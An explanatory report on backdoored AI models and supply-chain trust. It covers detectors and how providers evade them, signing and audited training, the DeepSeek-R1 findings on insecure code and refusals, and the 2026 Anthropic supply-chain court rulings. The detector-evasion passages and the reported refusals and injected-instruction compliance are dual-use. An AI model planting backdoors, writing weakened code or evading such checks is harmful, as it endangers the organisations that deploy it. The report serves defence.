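An alarm from Microsoft's scanner comes with a candidate trigger phrase that a person can test. Testing the phrases from 10,087 alarms would be a lot of work for a hub, but a hospital with one alarm could do it in an afternoon. An alarm is also more likely to be correct if the recipient already has reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from a certain uploader had a backdoor, about 91% of the scanner's alarms on that uploader's models would be correct.

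### What a trusted relative adds

Khilar recovers triggers without running the suspect at all. The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

For every token t in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly this change acts on the token in the early layers, which gives a score s(t). These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the clean models' scores for the same token:

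z(t) = (s(t) − clean average for t) / clean standard deviation for t

One backdoor had the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". Out of 49,152 tokens, the method ranked "ledger" first.

Khilar tested a detector that reads a model's weights and ranks tokens by how likely they are to be part of a backdoor's trigger. Using rules fixed in advance, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged during training, the detector still succeeded 12 times out of 14. However, the models had well under a billion parameters and were tested on a single artificial task. The backdoor also mostly doesn't depend on the changes to the weights the detector reads, because the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values.

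Haselhorst, Flek and Mai compare the suspect model's activations with those of a clean public model, the anchor, which can come from a different model family. They first fine-tune the anchor on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a large set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

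For a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, the difference on triggered prompts was about 200 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger probably won't have triggered prompts, so the smaller effect on related prompts matters more. That effect was 3.7 standard deviations for this backdoor and about half a standard deviation for another.

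The new prompts came in 518 groups. Haselhorst and colleagues graded how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the hidden behaviour, on a scale where 1 is ideal and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80. These are useful leads, but someone still has to read the list and decide whether anything is wrong. The researchers also included some groups because they were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. A trigger with no similar prompts in the collection would be harder to notice.

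### Providers who know the detector

In most of these tests, the people who planted the backdoors were not trying to evade the detector. A malicious provider could download the same detector, run it before publishing, and discard any model it flags. If a detector catches 88% of backdoored models and its misses are independent, a provider who trains ten versions has a 72% chance that the detector will miss at least one. Microsoft's results suggest this could work, since its scanner found the trigger in two versions of a small Qwen model but missed it in a third that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

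A provider can also train against the detector. Khilar added the detector's own score to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The method then failed on both backdoors at every penalty strength, while the attack still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. In another test, the attacker left more layers untouched than the method examines, then filled them with random noise of a realistic size. This also escaped detection without weakening the attack or reducing ordinary accuracy. In the penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but Khilar has no rule for picking that place without already knowing the trigger.

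Some detectors are harder to evade. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their activations close to the anchor's, and could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. They tried only one natural form of this attack, and their attacker did not know which ordinary prompts the defender would use. Hughes and colleagues used a similar training penalty to make backdoored models behave like the original on clean inputs. Backdoors that disable refusals then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty, and the largest model they tried lost about half of its general ability. But hostile-tone backdoors in the two smallest models still worked 79% to 93% of the time, so how much the penalty weakens a backdoor depends on what the attacker wants it to do.

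A provider may not need to train against the detector if it chooses a trigger that the detector never tests. Microsoft's scanner looks for a fixed phrase in front of a simple question. Matsuoka lists triggers without a fixed phrase, including an agent's set of permissions and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. A model with such a trigger could pass every test in a chat window and misbehave only once it is connected to the recipient's tools.

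## How can a provider show that a component is what it claims?

A test can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try, so recipients also look for evidence of where a model came from. Suppose the laboratory behind the hospital's language model makes three claims: the downloaded file is the one it released, it made the model by fine-tuning a named base model on a named collection of medical text, and the model behaves safely. A signature can establish the first claim. Checking the second requires training records or someone to repeat part of the training. The hospital has only tests and detectors for the third, because an honest laboratory can sign and document a model that it unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages.

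The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, divides claims in nearly the same way. Its third category covers any property of a model, such as a benchmark score. A signature on such a claim proves who made it and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false. The Coalition therefore leaves recipients to decide whose claims to believe, and to trust a signer less after a false claim. The risk of losing trust gives an established company a reason to be truthful, but it hardly deters someone with a new account who can easily open another.

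### What a signature covers

The fingerprint of a file, which cryptographers call a hash, shows whether two files are identical but not who published them. A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. Because a model usually consists of several files, the Coalition recommends signing one list, or manifest, with the hash H of each file:

M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …}

s = Sign(private key, M)

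The recipient uses the public key to check that s is a valid signature of M, then computes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. The check fails if anyone has changed the weights, the settings or the chat template since the laboratory signed. If a hub offers the same model in several formats, the recipient can check just the files it uses.

Anyone with the private key can sign anything, so the recipient still has to trust whoever controls it. The Sigstore service reduces this risk with certificates that expire soon after the signer logs in, and it records signatures in a public log. The recipient then depends on the login system too. Someone who took over the laboratory's account could probably still sign a false model, but the signature would appear in the log, where the laboratory might notice it.

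If the laboratory signs the weights only when it publishes them, an insider can alter them between the end of training and publication. The Coalition suggests signing them both when training ends and at publication.

The Coalition's claim that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if recipients know that the model should be signed and by whom. A hub that alters a model can also delete its signature, and a recipient who is used to unsigned models will not find that odd. The protection therefore depends on how many publishers sign. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which the Coalition's paper describes as a first for a major hub, but one company's catalogue does not show how common signing is on Hugging Face.

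Converting a model changes its hash, so converted copies need a further step. The converter can sign the new file and include a reference to the laboratory's signature on the original. The recipient then knows who converted the model and which original they claim to have used, but has to trust that the converter changed nothing else.

### Checking a model each time it loads

A recipient that checks a model's signature only after the download will miss later tampering on its own computers. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes checking a model each time it loads. This can be slow on an ordinary processor, where hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. At that rate, a model with eight billion parameters stored in the same way would take about two minutes. That delay would be fine for a hospital that starts its model once a day but too long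 for a company that constantly starts new copies.

Sentry does the hashing on the graphics processor that will run the model. It divides the weights into small blocks, hashes thousands of them at once, and combines the results in pairs until one hash remains. Its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method, depending on the model and the hash function. It can also hash each layer separately, so if a contractor was supposed to fine-tune only the last few layers, the client can confirm that the others are unchanged.

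Sentry protects against a malicious hub, an attacker on the network, and someone who alters files in the recipient's storage. It assumes that the signing provider is honest, that the recipient's system is secure, and that the service linking keys to identities works properly. It runs only on NVIDIA processors. Sentry does not record how the model was trained, so a malicious laboratory's backdoored weights would still pass the check.

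### Lists of components

An AI bill of materials covers part of the second claim. It is an inventory of a model's components that lists such things as the training data, base model, software and known limitations. The joint guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from seven other countries, tells organisations to require and maintain one.

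An inventory is most useful after somebody discovers a fault. If researchers find poisoned documents in a public data set, a recipient with good inventories can quickly work out which of its models used that data. However, providers write the inventories themselves, so a careless provider may leave things out and a malicious one can omit the poisoned data. Many honest providers would also struggle to complete an inventory, since developers often don't disclose their training data.

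### Recording each stage of the work

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel prototype that replaces the provider's own account with records that the computers produce during the work. The prototype relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps out even the company operating the machine. This environment can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running inside it.

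At each stage, such as preparing the data or training the model, Atlas does the following:

1. It hashes everything that goes in, including data, settings and existing weights.
2. It runs the work inside the protected environment and records what happens.
3. It hashes what comes out, and signs the whole record with a key that the hardware generated.
4. It includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so that the records form a chain.
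5. It adds the record to a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

A verifier checks that the expected parties signed the records, that the hashes match, and that no stage is missing or out of order. The verifier can do this without seeing the data, so a laboratory can keep its data a trade secret. But these checks show only that the laboratory used the data it declared. If those data contain 250 poisoned documents, the model will have a backdoor even though every record is correct.

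Atlas is designed to work even if the cloud company, the hub or the model's producer is dishonest, but it still requires trust in the hardware, the system that manages the keys, the verifiers, the model's users and whoever runs the log. Spoczynski and colleagues expect that model vendors may run some of these logs themselves. That would weaken the design considerably, because Atlas is meant to guard against dishonest vendors. A recipient would be better off relying on a log run by an independent organisation.

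The recording added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests, which covered fine-tuning BERT, a fairly small language model, and models that rank search results. Protection for graphics processors was also incomplete, and large models need many of them. The added time could be quite different for a laboratory training a leading model.

### Repeating part of the training elsewhere

A client that hires a cloud company to train a model can check the work without special hardware by having other companies repeat part of it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) divides a training job into short runs. A primary server does the whole job and returns the weights after each run. The client chooses some of the runs for other companies' servers to repeat from the same starting weights.

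Honest servers return different weights because training involves random choices and small differences between machines. Their models still behave much alike, but a model that has also been taught a backdoor behaves differently. Jia and colleagues measure the distance between any two models by hiding random parts of some sample pictures and comparing how each model's answers change.

Sixteen servers form 120 pairs. If eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs contain only honest servers, and the distances within these pairs are similar. The client doesn't know which pairs these are, so it looks for the 28 distances that vary least. It then tests whether the primary server is about as far from seven other servers as the servers in that group are from each other. If not, it rejects the primary's work.

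Jia and colleagues ran 15 such experiments, each with eight honest servers and eight that planted different backdoors. The method identified all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The researchers ran these "companies" themselves on separate machines, so the result shows how well the comparison works but not how real cloud companies behave.

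The method needed about six honest servers for reliable results, whatever the total number, so with only eight servers, three quarters had to be honest. With fewer than that, the researchers had to use a different statistical test with a threshold they admit was arbitrary.

The client also has to decide how much of the training to repeat. Let T be the number of training steps, k the steps in one run, m the number of repeated runs and n the number of servers. If a malicious primary can plant its backdoor in a single step, then

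chance of checking that step = m × k / T

extra training steps = m × k × (n − 1)

One of the jobs had 45 runs. A client that repeated nine of them on eight servers each would have a 20% chance of checking the run in which the server planted a backdoor, and would need 1.4 times as much extra training as the job itself. Checking all 45 would take seven times as much. The 20% chance is the worst case, because a backdoor planted early may fade unless the server keeps reinforcing it, and reinforcing it gives the client more chances to catch it.

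The most important assumption is that malicious servers do not cooperate. If several return the same backdoored model, the distances between their models are even smaller than those between honest servers' models. The method still worked when five of 15 models came from one dishonest company, but it could fail badly if such models equalled or outnumbered the honest ones. Attackers who knew the method and tried to imitate an honest model did not succeed in tests.

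Replication has been shown to work only for classifiers, mostly image classifiers. Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text. The client also needs its own data and training procedure, so the method doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. And if the client's data were poisoned, the honest servers would all train models with the same backdoor, and those models would agree with each other.

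### Auditing a model the customer never sees

Some companies fine-tune a closed model on a customer's data but never release the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer audit this work. Running the whole job inside a trusted execution environment would be far too slow. One image model took 210.7 seconds to train that way, compared with 6.8 seconds normally. AFTUNE therefore runs the job on ordinary hardware and uses the trusted environment only to check samples afterwards.

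The provider divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. During training, it saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the customer, so it cannot change them later. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. The protected environment recalculates them from the saved numbers and compares the results. The customer learns only whether they match.

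If the provider tampered with b blocks and the customer checks a share q of all blocks, the chance of catching it is approximately

1 − (1 − q)^b

Cheating that affects many blocks is therefore easy to catch. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of exposing a provider that skipped half of the training steps. But a provider that altered a tenth of the parameters in one step might affect only one block, which a customer who checked half of all blocks would have a 50% chance of finding. A customer can improve the odds by aiming the checks at a particular threat. If a tenth of the training examples were poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks would reveal it 35.9% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enter the model would reveal it 97.8% of the time.

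| Model | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 18% to 36% | 131 to 201 GB | 21 to 76 seconds |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 11% to 28% | 179 to 304 GB | 30 to 122 seconds |

The ranges depend on block size. Larger blocks require less time and storage during training but give the customer fewer chances to catch a small change. If the hospital used this service with the Llama model, one pass through its 20,000 patient notes would produce roughly 1.3 to 2 terabytes of saved numbers, provided the notes were about as long as the test examples. One customer could afford to store that much, but the expense would add up for a company that fine-tunes thousands of models.

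The audit can show that the provider started from the base model whose hash it published and followed the agreed procedure, but not that the base model was clean. The customer also has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, and the provider has to agree to install the system.

### Testing for a swapped model

AFTUNE can check ordinary answers in much the same way. The provider saves the intermediate numbers for each request, and the protected environment recalculates part of the answer with the agreed weights. If the provider had used a cheaper model, the numbers would differ. This works reliably only if the calculations use 32-bit precision. At the 16-bit precision tested, harmless rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate changes. However, a host would seldom have time to work out such a change while a customer waits.

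A customer whose host has not installed AFTUNE has fewer options. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a reference copy and compare the answers statistically. *Trusting What You Cannot See* also describes two methods that are more specialised. In one, SVIP, the host returns some of the model's internal numbers with each answer, which the customer uses to check which model produced it. SVIP also needs the host's cooperation, and it detects only model substitution.

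The other method, vTune, uses a backdoor to check the provider's work. The customer adds a few examples with a secret trigger to the training data and later checks whether the fine-tuned model responds to it. If it doesn't, the provider probably never did the fine-tuning. But the method catches only providers that skip the fine-tuning completely, so one that did a tenth of the agreed training might still pass.

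### Which measure works against which provider?

| Measure | Careless | Compromised | Self-interested | Malicious | Impersonator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No help | Exposes swapped files, unless the thief can also sign | No help with a hosted model | No help | Exposes a false copy |
| Component inventory | Helps to trace known faults | Helps to find affected models later | Little help | Entries may be false | Little help |
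| Signed records of each stage | Show what was really done | Expose changes made outside the recorded stages | Expose skipped stages | Expose a false account of the process, but not poison in the declared data | Expose a missing history |
| Replicated training | Not tested | Exposes backdoors added during training | Not tested | Exposes backdoors added during training | Does not apply |
| Audited service | Exposes wrong settings | Exposes tampering in the blocks checked | Exposes skipped training and swapped models | Exposes tampering in the blocks checked, but not a backdoored base model | Does not apply |

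The measures that restrict a malicious provider all require it to cooperate, either by running special software or by handing over its work in stages. A publisher of free weights has little reason to do so, and most of its recipients have no contract that would let them demand it. But a large customer of a training or hosting company can make an audit a condition of the sale.

### What governments and companies advise

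The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published the joint guidance as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025). The US National Security Agency (NSA) released it in March 2026, and the other participating countries are Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

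The guidance notes that hashes and signatures only verify that a file matches what its source published, so they miss any change made before publication. It recommends choosing reputable providers but treating everything from the web as untrusted. It also advises organisations to keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved, and to test each new version before using it. For outside services, New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest contracts that give the customer a right to audit. A customer might also use such a contract to get a system like AFTUNE installed.

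Some of the guidance's advice is weaker. A backdoor can survive pruning, and attackers can harden one against fine-tuning, yet the guidance lists both, along with compression, among "effective techniques" for reducing the risk of malicious changes. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which the recipient assembles the model from its parts and compares the hash with the provider's. Training seldom produces identical weights twice, so a different hash would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

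Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models in 2026. According to Help Net Security, it advises organisations to use signatures to confirm that a file is the one its publisher released before they test how it behaves, because no amount of behavioural testing can establish what the file is. If a model has no signature, the guidance advises them to record its integrity as an open risk.

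The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the tested file. If the hospital tests one copy and a supplier later installs another, the 490 correct drafts are not evidence about the second copy. But many recipients may stop after the first step, because a valid signature is easy to obtain and looks reassuring. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, and keeping safeguards that an organisation can update quickly, such as filters, access restrictions, request limits and human oversight. The advice is reasonable, although NVIDIA has an interest in promoting the signing standard it uses because it helped define it.

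### Limiting what an untrusted model can do

A recipient often can't establish any of the three claims, for instance when an anonymous account has published the only suitable model. The recipient can still restrict what the model is able to do, whoever made it.

Some model files run a program as they load, so the first limits have to be in place before anyone opens the file. The joint guidance recommends formats that contain only weights and cannot run code, and finds that they rarely have significant drawbacks. A recipient can also open the file on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or patient records.

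Once the model is running, the safest approach is to give it only the access its task needs. To steal patient notes, a backdoor needs access to the notes and a way to send them out. The hospital could use one model to read notes without a network connection, and a separate one to search medical websites without access to the notes. Neither model could leak the notes alone, as long as no text passes automatically from the first to the second.

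Limiting how many records the model receives helps when the hospital can't remove its access completely. Suppose the software passes the model one patient's record per request and allows 200 requests a day. A backdoor that activated every time could then expose at most 200 records a day rather than the whole archive, and staff would have some time to notice unusual traffic.

Permissions cannot stop a component from giving a wrong answer within its permitted task, so the recipient also needs to check the output independently. The joint guidance suggests comparing several models trained separately on the same problem, so that a compromised one stands out. For example, two models could each list a patient's medicines, and a pharmacist could review any disagreement. Using two models roughly doubles the computation, and it helps only if they have different origins, because two fine-tuned versions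 of the same base model could share a backdoor and make the same mistake.

Restrictions also protect less as the model's job requires more access. A model that summarises notes needs very few permissions, but a coding agent may be unable to work without permission to read a company's source code, run commands and download software.

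## Does it matter whether the provider meant harm?

Limits on what a model can do protect equally well against sabotage and honest mistakes. But a recipient that finds a dangerous fault still has to decide whether to ask the provider for a repair, sue the provider, or stop using all of its products. That decision seems to depend on whether the provider meant harm, and often the only evidence of intent is how the model behaves.

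### Can behaviour reveal intent?

Suppose a classifier reads stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. Somebody may have planted a backdoor, or an honest developer may have taken most of the speed limit photographs along a road with yellow marker posts. In the second case, the network could have learned that yellow near a sign means "speed limit", because training strengthens any clue that reduces errors. Anyone who discovers this accidental flaw can exploit it with a sticker.

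This would be one of the natural trojans that complicated detection in the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a model might miss a cow on a beach or detect one in an empty field. They write that natural trojans blur the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one, and that some methods developed to find backdoors can also help find and fix these flaws. A detector that flags a model nobody tampered with may therefore have found a real weakness.

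How far a fault points to sabotage depends on how often honest training produces the same fault:

odds of sabotage, given the fault = prior odds × P(fault | sabotage) / P(fault | honest training)

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is sabotaged, and that half of the sabotaged models misread signs with stickers on them, as do 5% of the others. A model that misreads these signs then has only about a 1% chance of being sabotaged. Now suppose that half of the sabotaged models instead contain a command that uploads passwords to one particular server, and that training without sabotage would produce this command in one model in a million. A model containing the command then has a more than 99% chance of being sabotaged. These numbers are invented, but they show why a specific action that benefits somebody is much stronger evidence of sabotage than a wrong label.

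Even the password command shows only that somebody sabotaged the model, not whether it was the laboratory or a thief with its login.

### DeepSeek-R1 and political topics

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a fault that is harder to interpret. Its researchers tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the answers. They added background details that should not affect the code, such as where the customer was based, to programming tasks, and sent about 30,000 prompts to each model in the comparison.

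Without such details, 19% of R1's programs contained vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, which amounts to about eight more vulnerable programs in every 100. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning text.

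CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. Its hypothesis was that training R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content had given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Other researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly elsewhere.

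The size of the effect fits that explanation better than a planted backdoor. The sabotaged agents in *SilentCall* responded to their trigger at least 99.6% of the time, and an attacker would gain little from eight extra vulnerable programs in 100. This is not conclusive, though, because a weak effect is easier to deny. Settling the question would probably require DeepSeek's training data and internal records. Either way, a customer in Tibet needs to do extra checks on R1's code.

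### How strong is the evidence against a provider?

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks on a four-level scale. The examples in the table are illustrations, not his own classifications.

| Level | What the evidence consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built an attack and measured it under controlled conditions | *Sleeper Agents* |
| B | A released model or program, unmodified, behaves in a way that matters for security, but nobody has shown malice | DeepSeek-R1's code |
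| C | Somebody has confirmed a malicious file in circulation or a real compromise | Harmful pickle files on Hugging Face |
| D | Somebody asserts a motive or capability without a reproducible observation | A claim that a government ordered a backdoor, with no model that shows one |

The levels apply to each step of an attack separately. If one experiment shows that a backdoor survives fine-tuning and another shows that a backdoored agent can steal files, both findings are at Level A, but the combined attack is only a scenario. Matsuoka also doesn't raise an event's level just because a secondary source repeats it.

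The scale is good at stopping people from presenting a laboratory result as an accusation. It is less useful for assigning blame, because it grades the evidence that an event happened, not who was responsible. Investigators can confirm that a file is malicious (Level C) even if its apparent publisher's account was stolen.

### Does the provider's country matter?

Matsuoka does not treat a provider's nationality, legal jurisdiction or brand as evidence of a backdoor or as a technical category of risk, mainly because any intermediary could also have planted a backdoor. Public hubs hold files from all over the world, so a "Chinese model" may have reached its recipient through an American company and a Canadian volunteer. He wants recipients to judge each specific file by its history and behaviour.

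He also acknowledges that the original developer has unusually broad power, because it controls the training, the evaluation and the records of both. The case for considering nationality starts from that power, because a government may be able to compel a developer that means no harm. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A developer under such an order would resemble a compromised provider, except that it couldn't freely warn its customers or remove the intruder.

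This argument concerns the prior odds in the formula above. Inspection can't reliably rule out sabotage, so the prior matters, and a buyer of critical systems has reason to consider who could put pressure on the provider. But nobody knows whether such a law makes sabotage twice as likely or a thousand times as likely, and the fact that a government has this power is not evidence that it has used it on a particular model.

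The US government, like China's, claims power over AI companies. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions it wanted. Foreign buyers who take Chinese law into account should consider this warning too.

US government tests of Chinese models provide little evidence for or against sabotage. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government claims more often than the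 American models did.

The evaluation came from a government that competes with China, although other researchers could repeat tests like these. Its results are good reasons to keep a model with such weak defences away from untrusted text and valuable credentials. But one would also expect weak defences from a developer that spent less on safety training, so they are poor evidence of a hidden purpose.

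Jurisdiction matters more for a hosted model than for downloaded weights. A host already receives its customers' prompts, so a government could order it to hand them over. As Matsuoka points out, weights on a machine without a network connection can't send data anywhere, whatever their developer intended.

### Two American definitions of supply chain risk

In 2026 two American courts had to decide whether a provider can be a supply chain risk without meaning harm. The provider, Anthropic, had stated its restrictions openly.

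American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

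On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress requires challenges under the second law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defence authorisation act for 2011. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define supply chain risk in similar terms, but a few important words differ.

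| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
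| What the law protects | National security systems | Certain information technology products and the information on them |

Under both laws, the official must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California ruling

The government's case under the first law rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" over the military, and that this alone met the legal definition. He also warned that the department would depend on an opaque model from a hostile company, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's public criticism and its questions about one use of Claude raised the risk of sabotage by the company.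 The government asked the judge to defer to the department's expertise in predicting such risks.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She read the law as covering "covert acts or hacks", and found that openly stating a position on contract terms didn't qualify as either. Congress was worried about suppliers slipping malicious or counterfeit code into military systems, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Even with the greatest deference, she found no stated reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models. She wrote that the law would hardly limit the department if stubbornness in a negotiation made a supplier an adversary.

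Lin also doubted that the government believed its own account. The government had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. On March 4, after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

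Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier of critical AI creates for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). He accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer another supplier, and Lin agreed the department was free to choose one. But it doesn't show that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, which was the question under the first law.

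### Can a vendor alter a model it has delivered?

Part of the case depended on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude while the department was using it. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector work replied in a sworn statement that the company only supplies the model, which then runs on systems Anthropic cannot reach. According to the statement, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A model also can't receive a small update as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud companies test before they use it.

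The government offered no evidence to rebut this. Michael repeated his warning in a declaration on March 17, but a second declaration a week later dealt only with the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" replacement. Lin treated the change as a sign that the original reasons were a pretext. According to a law firm's summary of the ruling on Mondaq, she thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if the department had consulted it first.

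On these facts, Anthropic was closer to a publisher of weights than to a hosting company. It couldn't change the copy it had delivered, but it fully controlled the next one. The government's narrower argument is technically sound, because no test can rule out a hidden backdoor in a new model. But the argument applies equally to every other supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and the others.

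The judges in Washington were less interested in whether the model could be controlled remotely. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and asked whether the department could still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The government had abandoned its claim about altering a deployed model, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply new versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

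The two courts also described Anthropic's power differently. Lin found that the usage terms for military work were purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both statements could be true, since Lin was describing a model the department already had and Katsas what Anthropic could train a model to do.

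### "What Anthropic does, not why"

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and that training had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

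The facts behind both examples are less clear than the majority's summary suggests. The refusals Lin examined in California, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve them. The military dispute began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and the company's chief executive later told the department he did not object to that use. The department could still reasonably wonder what would happen next time, but neither incident involved concealment.

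The main legal question was whether the second law requires malice. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only similar conduct. The majority disagreed, holding that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

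RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". According to Channel 24's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian report based on Ars Technica's coverage, the majority also didn't dispute Lin's conclusions that the first law requires bad intent and that Anthropic had none. So the courts disagree much less about Anthropic's motives than about whether motives matter, and the difference in wording lets them reach opposite results.

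The text gives some support to each side. When Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, it already had the first law's narrower wording, which suggests it wanted something broader. It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority defined "manipulate" as to "arrange, operate, or control", and everyone who designs software does that. The only remaining limits are the rest of the definition and the requirement that exclusion be necessary, with no milder alternative.

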